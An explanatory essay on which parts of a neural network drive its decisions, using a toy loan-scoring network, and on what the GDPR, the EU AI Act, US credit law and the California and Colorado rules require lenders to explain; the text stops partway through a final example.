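# Which parts of a neural network drive its decisions, and what the law asks to be disclosed

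## Networks, parts and what it means for a part to matter

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into an output through many small multiplications and additions. Developers choose its layout and a training procedure, and training then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes out the rules it ends up following. A lender might use such a network to calculate a risk score from facts about each loan applicant, and refuse anyone whose score is too high. A refused applicant may well ask which part of the network produced the refusal, and several laws entitle people to some explanation of this kind. To answer, one must first define what counts as a part and what it takes for a part to have produced something.

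### A loan network small enough to check by hand

The *architecture* of a network is the types of layer it has, how they connect, and how many adjustable numbers they hold. The *weights*, or parameters, are the values of those numbers after training. An *activation* is an intermediate value the network computes for a particular input. Architecture and weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, while activations change.

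A made-up loan network shows the difference, and will serve as the running example. It has three inputs: the applicant's debt *d*, income *i* on the same scale, and a postcode score *p*, where a higher score counts against the applicant. The first layer computes two activations:

a = ReLU(d − i)

b = ReLU(p)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. So *a* measures how far debt exceeds income, and *b* passes on the postcode score. The output is

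r = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

and the lender refuses the loan when *r* is at least 1. Neither *a* nor *b* can fall below zero, so *r* simply equals *a* + *b* until that sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1 however large the sum gets. Two applicants apply.

| Applicant | d | i | p | a | b | r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | refusal |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approval |

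For X the last step is ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 2 − 1 = 1. For Y it is ReLU(0) − ReLU(−1) = 0.

The weights here are the multipliers in the formulas: 1 on debt, −1 on income, 1 on the postcode score, and a few more in the output step. These are hand-picked, though training would normally set them. Changing the postcode weight from 1 to 0 leaves the architecture the same, but the postcode no longer affects anyone's result.

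### Inside a transformer

Real networks are far larger, and most research on their insides concerns one architecture, the transformer, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing itself, and adds the result of its computation back in.

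Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer L as a sum:

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the initial encoding of the tokens, and each bracket holds what one layer added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step between layers. Because the formula is a sum, an analyst can at least ask how much each term contributed.

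The "Attn" terms come from *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. A head computes a query for the token it is working on, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the mix that the head adds to the stream. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". At the last token, a few heads in the late layers attend to the earlier names and copy the one that fits.

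The "MLP" terms come from *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token's numbers separately. An MLP layer multiplies a token's numbers by one table of weights, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second table. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons, or single activations, as the residual stream has numbers per token. The loan network is a tiny MLP with no attention heads or residual stream.

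### Four things a part can be

The most natural reply to X names an *input*, such as the postcode score. Inputs aren't strictly part of the network, but many explanation tools work at this level. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort such tools by whether they attribute the output to inputs, internal components or training examples. Training data is also outside the finished network, though it may best explain why the postcode carries any weight. Much of that literature calls an input a "feature", but here the word means something inside the network.

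A *component* is a named part of a network, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. In the loan network, the units that compute *a* and *b* are components. For larger networks, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual candidates, from the whole output of a layer down to one attention head, a group of neurons or a single neuron. A whole layer is quick to test, but it combines many smaller parts. Groups of neurons allow a finer answer, but *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, which is too many to test them all.

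A worse problem with components is that the architecture may divide the network in the wrong places. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. This motivates the third candidate, the *feature*, which is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for a concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the concept and be causally relevant to it.

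A small change to the loan network shows why it can help to examine combinations of neurons. Suppose the network stored u = a + b and v = a − b instead of *a* and *b*. For X, *u* would be 2 and *v* would be 0. We couldn't work out how far debt exceeds income from either number alone, but it is exactly half their sum. The network would still represent this concept, as a direction across two neurons.

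Finally, a part can be a set of *weights*. The weight of 1 on the postcode score is part of the lender's system and applied to both X and Y, though it had no effect on Y because Y's score was zero. An activation such as *b* = 1 is specific to X's case. In a network this small, the input *p*, its weight, the unit that computes *b* and the concept "bad postcode" correspond so closely that distinguishing them can seem unnecessary. In a transformer they don't, and an explanation in terms of one can't replace an explanation in terms of another. Barez and colleagues make this point about input scores, which indicate which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the model processes them.

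### Three ways to matter

Barez and colleagues define the two stricter senses. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

With Y as the comparison case, removing *a* or *b* means setting it to zero, its value for Y. If only *a* is removed from X's calculation, the sum falls from 2 to 1, *r* stays at 1, and the lender still refuses. Removing only *b* has the same result. Removing both lowers *r* to 0. So neither *a* nor *b* is necessary for X's refusal, but each is sufficient, because giving Y either one would lead to a refusal as well.

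The same holds for inputs. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes one line of work that looks for minimal sets of inputs that, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant. X has two such sets, so two analysts could each report a different one and both be right. A postcode score of 1 guarantees refusal whatever the debt and income, and a debt of 3 with an income of 2 guarantees it whatever the postcode.

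*Contributing* is the loosest sense. Suppose the lender used *a* + *b* to set an interest rate, with one extra point for each unit. X would pay two points more than Y, and removing either activation would reduce the difference to one point. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses names from electronics for the three patterns. In an AND gate, every incoming signal is necessary. In an OR gate, any one signal is enough, which is how the loan network behaves for X. In an ADDER gate, each signal adds its own share.

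OR gates are a problem for the ordinary idea of a cause. The philosopher David Lewis held that one event depends causally on another if it would happen with the other and would not happen without it. By that test, X's refusal depends neither on the debt nor on the postcode. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the classic example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and shatter it. The bottle would still break without either one of the rocks, so it seems that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In Mueller's neural version, which is very close to X, two neurons each push a third almost to its maximum, so removing one has little effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes, rightly for X, that a part may have played a causal role even if removing it changes nothing.

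The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offer a fix, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts a later, modified version of it. An analyst may hold some quantities at their actual values, and then looks for a minimal set of other quantities whose change prevents the outcome. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) applies the idea to two arsonists, either of whose matches would start the fire. Preventing the fire requires changing both matches, so together they are the cause and each is a part of it. If *a*, *b* and *r* are the only variables, the method gives the same kind of answer for X's refusal, which seems sensible.

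However, whether *a* counts as a cause by itself depends on which variables the analyst lists. The analyst can add the second term of the output formula, ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 for X, and the definition allows it to be held at 1. Setting *a* to zero then makes *r* equal to 1 − 1 = 0, so the lender approves the loan and *a* counts as a cause by itself. The network and the applicant are the same as before, and the analyst has only described the calculation in more detail.

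X is a partly realistic case. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over the copying of names when someone disables the heads that normally do it. Mueller counts that as a different pattern, *preemption*, because the backups stay idle until the main heads fail, whereas X's two reasons are both active at once. In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown X's pattern, simultaneous overdetermination, in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up. Chen and colleagues have since reported OR gates in GPT-2 small, where cutting one connection barely changed the output. They describe these mostly as backup paths for the same function, so it's unclear how many resemble X.

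Credit data gives more direct evidence of the gap between the senses. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) took the inputs that two popular scoring methods ranked highest and checked whether changing one of them alone could reverse a model's output. On a German credit dataset, none of the top-ranked inputs could do so more than half the time, and the figure was often below 30%, so a high score is poor evidence that an input is necessary.

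A part is *decision-relevant*, then, if changing it would alter the decision. The term means little until someone states which changes they considered and what they compared the case with. If we change one activation at a time, nothing in X's first layer qualifies, but if we change two together, both do.

### One refusal, or refusals in general

Sharkey and colleagues trace different strands of research to different questions, such as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" The same split appears in work on *circuits*, subsets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that researchers find for a capability, using a whole dataset of examples, from circuits for a single query.

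A third applicant, with a debt of 2.5, an income of 2 and a postcode score of 0.5, shows why the difference matters. Both *a* and *b* are 0.5, *r* is exactly 1, and the lender refuses. Removing either activation lowers *r* to 0.5, and the lender approves the loan. The weights are the same as for X, but for this applicant the network behaves as an AND gate. Setting *b* to zero reverses the decision for one in three applicants. That average is correct, but it would mislead X, because setting *b* to zero doesn't change X's refusal.

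Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that these are separate levels of evidence, so an average effect over many inputs does not justify a claim about what would have happened in one case. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They also hold that claims about one case are largely unverifiable without further controls. In the loan network, anyone can rerun X with *a* set to zero, so this sounds too strong there. But a claim about one case must also specify what stays fixed, and even for X's refusal there were two answers, depending on that choice.

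General claims can also be matters of degree. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) treats the sufficiency of *x* for *y* as the probability of *y* given *x*, and its necessity as the probability of *x* given *y*. A postcode score of 1 or more has a sufficiency of 1 for refusal, because everyone with such a score is refused. If a fifth of the people refused have such a score, its necessity is 0.2. That figure depends on who applies, so it would change with next month's applicants even if the lender did not change the network.

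A regulator can check whether this lender penalises postcodes by examining the network's weights, without looking at any applicant, but answering X's question requires the activations the network produces for X.

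## What the law entitles an affected person to be told

What a person refused credit may demand to know depends on where they live and whether anyone at the lender took part in the decision. European data protection law entitles people to information about the "logic involved". The EU's AI Act requires the lender to explain the "main elements" of the decision, and US credit law requires it to give the "principal reasons". None of these phrases comes from computer science or refers to a neuron, an attention head or a weight. Whoever writes the explanation first has to determine which requirements apply, because a list of reasons that satisfies US law may be too little for an applicant in Austria.

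### A phone contract at ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right of access to the data that an organisation, the "controller", holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) extends this right to automated decisions. The controller must disclose that it makes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person. This duty applies at least to decisions under Article 22, which a system makes without human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so X's refusal would qualify if the network's score determined the outcome.

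The leading authority on these words is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman identified as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her finances as too weak.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let CK understand how the agency had forecast her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had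 done enough. The agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling, so she went to Vienna's Administrative Court.

The judges there saw clear signs that the agency had explained a different calculation from the one behind CK's assessment, a more serious fault than a thin explanation. The information it sent her, including a score, showed a very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had found her unfit for a 10-euro contract.

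Telling an applicant that two factors were weighted equally can be useless even when it is true. The loan network gives the debt gap and the postcode score the same weight, 1. The lender could truthfully say this to both X, whom it refused, and Y, whom it approved, so it would not explain why their outcomes differed.

The agency only scored CK; the operator turned her away. Article 15(1)(h) can still apply to the agency, as Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled, explained in the Opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. It is less clear how far the definition of an automated decision extends. In 2025 the Court was asked whether an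 online shop makes one when it withholds "buy now, pay later" from customers with a poor rating. The question arose from an Austrian consumer association's suit against a shop, as MLex reported in *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025).

### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. According to the judgment, the expert listed four items as the minimum. Each has a counterpart in the loan network.

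| The expert's item | What X would receive |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | debt 3, income 2, postcode score 1 |
| The mathematical formula for the score | the formulas for *a*, *b* and *r*, with their weights |
| The value the person received for each factor | *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | *a* is 0 for anyone whose income is at least equal to their debt; *b* is 0 for any postcode score of 0 or less |

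With this list, X could redo the whole calculation by hand and find that the debt gap and the postcode were each enough for a refusal. The list covers inputs, architecture, weights and activations, so it is about as complete as an explanation of a small model can be. An equivalent list for a transformer would contain billions of numbers.

The expert also asked for a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. Richard de la Tour describes the report somewhat differently. In his account, the agency had to supply at least 25 comparable cases from the same period, with the names left in, and the expert also asked for "the essential parts of the algorithm", meaning the formula and an intelligible explanation of every value in it.

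The Vienna court used this language when it referred the case to Luxembourg. It asked whether the "logic involved" includes the "parts of the algorithm" necessary for transparency, which is very close to X's question about the parts of the network. It also asked whether CK was entitled to be told the parameters and input variables, their influence on her rating and their origin. Finally, it asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can use it to verify that it is accurate.

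### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice first reworded the question to ask whether a person may demand "an exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles that the controller applied (paragraph 38), but its answer does not use the word "exhaustive". Under paragraph 58, CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court arrived at the words "procedure" and "principles" partly by comparing translations. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles.

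The rest of the court's reasoning rests on the purpose of the information. Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it (paragraphs 55 and 56). The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 59, neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets this standard. On this view, a lender could not meet it by e-mailing X a file of weights.

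Under paragraph 61, the controller must explain the operations, however complex they are, in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the system used. A lender cannot just hand over the network and leave X to make sense of it, or claim that the network cannot be explained. It has to give an explanation that is simpler than the model but still true of it, and much of the technical work in this field is an attempt to do that.

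The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have altered the decision. The Court left the choice to the national court, so counterfactual explanations are acceptable but not compulsory.

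Such a statement can easily be wrong, as X's case shows. X's debt and postcode were each enough for a refusal, so "you would have got the loan with less debt" is false, and so is "you would have got the loan at another address". A lender that varied one of these at a time would find that neither change led to approval, and might conclude that neither factor mattered. A true statement has to describe a change in both. If X's debt were 2.4 and the postcode score 0.5, *a* + *b* would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the lender would approve the loan.

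The strictest requirement in the ruling may come from the word "actually", which the Court applied in paragraph 65 to the contradiction in CK's file. If the real profiling gave a different result from the one the agency had told her about, the agency must explain the difference, along with the procedure and principles that produced the real result. A controller therefore cannot satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by describing a simpler model that it did not use. Engineers would call this requirement faithfulness, meaning that the explanation must match what the full model does. The Court did not specify how close the match has to be.

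The agency must give CK a true explanation, but the judgment does not make clear how far she may go in checking it or whether she is entitled to the means to do so. Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information must let people verify its accuracy, and must show an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court of Justice did not repeat this phrase, and said about verification only that the right to check one's own data comes from the general right of access in Article 15, not from point (h) (paragraph 63).

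Richard de la Tour also thought that an explanation should describe the criteria and their weighting. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities similarly recommend disclosing the factors and their "weight" at an aggregate level. This suits a scorecard that adds up points, but is less suitable for a network, because the same weights can work as an OR gate for one applicant and as an AND gate for another. The Court seems wise to have left weighting out of its answer.

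It also left CK's own case open. More than five years after she first won, the Vienna court still has to decide what the agency must send her.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

The agency had relied on secrecy from the start. Austria's Data Protection Act supported this position, generally excluding the right of access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. According to Richard de la Tour, the Austrian Supreme Court also regards a profiling algorithm as a trade secret.

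The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out an exclusion of this kind (paragraph 75). Trade secrets and other customers' data can limit what a person is told, but they cannot justify refusing all information. The interests must be weighed in each case, and a national parliament may not fix the result in advance. A controller that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides, instead of the controller, whether the person may see all of it or only part (paragraphs 74 and 76).

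Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because people have no right to the technical details of an algorithm, and a plain-language account of the criteria rarely reveals them. But if someone doubts the account, the only proof may be the weights or the files of 25 other customers. The Vienna court had pointed out that if only a judge sees such material, the person affected can hardly check or contest it.

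Under Article 58 of the GDPR, supervisory authorities can also obtain all the information they need for their tasks. When a lender in the EU gives the affected person a short explanation in plain language, an authority can therefore demand the model behind it and check the explanation against the model. Even if the person never reads a technical record of the network, the authority may need that record to judge whether the lender's explanation is accurate.

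Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft of Article 22 would let a fully automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would make automated refusals easier to justify, but it would probably not end the duty to explain them, because they would still fall under Article 22. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes negotiations between the institutions as the next step. The present rules apply until the institutions adopt a text.

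### The "main elements" of a decision under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes in its overview, credit scoring. The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, must explain "the main elements of the decision taken" and the AI system's role in the procedure. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

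Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, even if the system did not decide alone. If a loan officer reads the network's score and then refuses X, the refusal would fall under Article 86, though perhaps not under Article 22 of the GDPR. The new right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for a fully automated refusal.

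The subject of the explanation also differs, because Article 86 concerns the decision, and the network may be only one contribution to it. If the loan officer refused X mainly because a payslip looked forged, the payslip would be a main element even though the network never processed it. The Act does not define "main elements", and a lender could reasonably take the phrase to mean the decisive facts about the applicant, without how the network combined them.

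In November 2024, the Sofia District Court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a consumer to know the elements and parameters used to produce a telecoms company's automated invoices, according to the Court of Justice's notice of *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The company had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected to the automatic calculation of the fees. The court referred 17 questions in all, as Inside Global Tech reports in *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). A phone bill is hard to fit into any of the categories of Annex III, so the case is a poor test of what the main elements of a credit decision would be.

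It is hard to tell when Article 86 takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which hold the main high-risk obligations, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The article's wording is also unchanged in the consolidated text, which Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Read on its own, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

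Article 111(2) may remove most of the right to an explanation under Article 86. It exempts the "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's date of application, unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. The Act counts deployers as operators. If the relevant date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027, every credit-scoring system in use today came into service before it, and its deployer owes no explanation under Article 86. Nobody would be able to use the right during its first 16 months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

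A refused applicant could reply that the amending regulation's preamble explains the exemption in terms of product units, certification and the provider's obligations, and that a lender can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. However, Article 111(2) exempts operators from "this Regulation" as a whole. A lender could add that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are themselves in Section 1 of Chapter III, so no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. These arguments make a claim under Article 86 before that date look weak, and someone in X's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

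Enforcement may also be uneven, because each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 86. The Act's fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover apply only to listed provisions, which do not include Article 86.

### "Principal reasons" in US credit law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks were in common use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, normally gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the applicant an *adverse action notice*. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. These rules apply whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

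The statement must be specific and give the principal reason or reasons. Citing the creditor's internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not omit a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. If the loan network rejected X in Ohio, the lender could not list the debt and omit the postcode.

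In another respect, the American duty is much lighter than the European one. The commentary states that creditors need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a creditor can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. X's notice could therefore consist of two phrases, one about debt relative to income and one about the location of X's home. X would learn which inputs mattered, but not that improving only one of them would not have helped.

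The commentary also describes how a creditor may choose the principal reasons for a decision made by a scoring system. The creditor may cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The two methods can rank the reasons differently. In the loan network a high value counts against the applicant, so X's reasons are the factors on which X is furthest above the average. Suppose applicants who only just got a loan average 0.8 for *a* (debt) and 0.1 for *b* (postcode), while all applicants average 0.2 and 0.7. X has 1 for each. Compared with those who only just got a loan, X is 0.2 higher on debt and 0.9 higher on postcode, so postcode is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, X is 0.8 higher on debt and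 0.3 higher on postcode, so debt is the main reason. X's notice would list both either way, but for a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which four the notice lists.

Both methods rely on each factor having its own score, as in a traditional scorecard. A network that combines its inputs in several layers has no such scores, so the lender must first construct them using an input attribution method. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, told creditors in Circular 2022-03 that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that not understanding their own model is no defence.

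The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the duty it interpreted comes from the statute and the regulation, which both remain. In November 2025 the CFPB also proposed changes to Regulation B, but these concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the notices. A lender that cannot say why its network refused X still breaches the written rule, though it can be less sure than before how the agency would respond.

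A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender buys a credit score from a credit bureau. The lender must then also tell the applicant the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally at most four, in order of importance. Under the commentary on Regulation B, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA. The factors explain the score, but the ECOA requires the reasons for the refusal. An applicant with a mediocre score may have been refused for another reason, such as too low an income for the loan.

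### California and Colorado from January 2027

California's privacy agency has issued rules that use the term "logic", as European law does. They apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. On request, a business must give a consumer enough information about the technology's logic to understand how it processed their personal information to produce an output about them. The business must also explain how it used that output in its decision. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

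The explanation California requires is closer to *Dun & Bradstreet* than to Regulation B, because the consumer learns how the system used the data and not only which data counted. Under the rules, the answer may include "parameters". A business can more sensibly read this word as meaning the factors and settings that shaped the result than in the engineer's sense of weights, because a list of weights would not help anyone understand how the system had handled their data. California also lets businesses withhold trade secrets from their answers, without the review by a court or authority that the GDPR requires.

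The rules would often not help X, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and that act usually covers a bank's loan files. A job applicant rejected by a screening network would have a better claim.

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 AI law with narrower rules on automated decision-making technology. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers technology that processes personal data and that organisations use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a loan, job, housing or insurance. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must give the consumer a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Consumers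 may also request the personal data that the system used, correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review.

"Materially influence" raises the same problem about causes as X's refusal, but for the system as a whole. Suppose a loan officer saw X's bad score but would have refused X whatever the score was. Removing the score would not change the outcome, yet the score alone was enough for a refusal. A deployer that wanted to avoid the act could claim that many refusals would have happened without the score. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 2027 to clarify what deployers have to disclose after an adverse outcome, and these may narrow the loophole.

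Colorado's act requires developers to give technical documentation to deployers rather than consumers. It must cover intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and human review. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. Consumers cannot sue under the act itself. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must first allow 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

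The table compares the main duties, using the kinds of part that apply to the loan network.

| Law | Who must tell whom what | Which sense of "part" | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A controller tells a person who faced a significant, fully automated decision the procedure and principles it actually applied | Inputs and, in outline, how the system used them; no general right to weights | May 2018 |
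| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer of a high-risk system tells an adversely affected person the main elements of the decision and the system's role | The whole system as one part of a wider procedure; probably also the decisive inputs | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but Article 111(2) probably exempts systems in service before 2 December 2027 |
| ECOA and Regulation B | A creditor tells a refused applicant the specific principal reasons | Inputs that the creditor actually considered or scored, without how or why they counted | In force |
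| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A business tells a consumer, on request, the logic behind an output and how it used that output | Inputs and how the system processed them | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A deployer tells a consumer, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, what role the technology played | The whole system | 1 January 2027 |

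## What technical documentation and model weights reveal

An applicant such as X gets an explanation in plain language. Supervisors, and firms that build on another company's model, get technical documents about the system, and some may also obtain the weights. The documents and weights seem more likely than the explanation to show which part of the network produced a refusal.

### What providers write down, and who may read it

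The AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to prepare technical documentation before anyone uses the system. A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The EU postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027.

The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation. Under point 2, the provider describes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider also describes the system architecture, which here means how pieces of software fit together. One piece might fetch an applicant's bank records, another run the network, and a third compare the score with the cut-off. A provider could describe all three accurately without explaining what happens inside the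 network.

"Parameters" is as vague here as in California's rules, and could mean either weights or factors such as income. The *Model Documentation Form*, an EU template for a different kind of model, suggests a third reading by putting the same phrase under the training process. Its sample answer mentions random starting weights, the optimisation method and the number of passes over the data. On that reading, a lender could fill in this part of the file without mentioning the postcode. A supervisor of credit scoring will presumably want to know which factors count, but the Act does not define the word.

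The main readers of this file are *market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that enforce the Act. For a bank, this is normally its financial supervisor. According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, these authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training and test data where their work requires it. They get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found the other evidence insufficient. The access rules do not mention weights. Source code normally means instructions that people wrote, so an authority that wanted the weights might have to argue that the term covers them, or rely on its more general powers.

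A deployer that buys its system receives instructions for use instead. These state how accurate the system is, how to interpret its output and, "where applicable", what the system can provide to help explain that output. A bank could therefore owe X an explanation without having seen the Annex IV file.

Separate lists cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Annex XI lists what a model's provider must have ready for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. Annex XII lists what the provider must give companies that build the model into their own products. Both lists include the architecture and the number of parameters, but only Annex XI includes design specifications.

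The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code, combines the two lists. It recommends 20 words for the architecture, giving "a transformer architecture" as an example, and 100 words for the design specifications. Oliver and Bommasani explain in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* that downstream companies should get their items without asking, while authorities must request theirs and may ask only for what they strictly need. Everyone who receives the information must respect its confidentiality.

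| Item | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Annex IV file on a high-risk system | Market surveillance authorities; certification bodies where one is involved; bodies that protect fundamental rights, through the market surveillance authority |
| Source code of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authorities, as a last resort |
| Instructions for use | Deployers |
| Short description of a high-risk system's inputs and "operating logic" | Mostly anyone, through an EU database |
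| General-purpose model: architecture (20 words) | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
| General-purpose model: design specifications (100 words) | AI Office, national authorities |
| General-purpose model: number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | AI Office |
| General-purpose model: number of parameters, as a range | National authorities, downstream companies |

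The last row appears to conflict with the law. Annex XII entitles downstream companies to the "number of parameters", but the form gives them only one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion. A company that wants the actual number has a decent argument because, under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Two loan networks with the same architecture entry

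Someone might accurately describe the loan network on such a form in 14 words, as a "ReLU network with three inputs, two layers of two units each and one output".

Suppose the lender changes the postcode weight from 1 to 0. The wording of the entry stays the same. The number of parameters also stays the same, because a weight of zero still counts as a parameter. A new applicant, Z, has a debt of 2, an income of 2 and a postcode score of 1.

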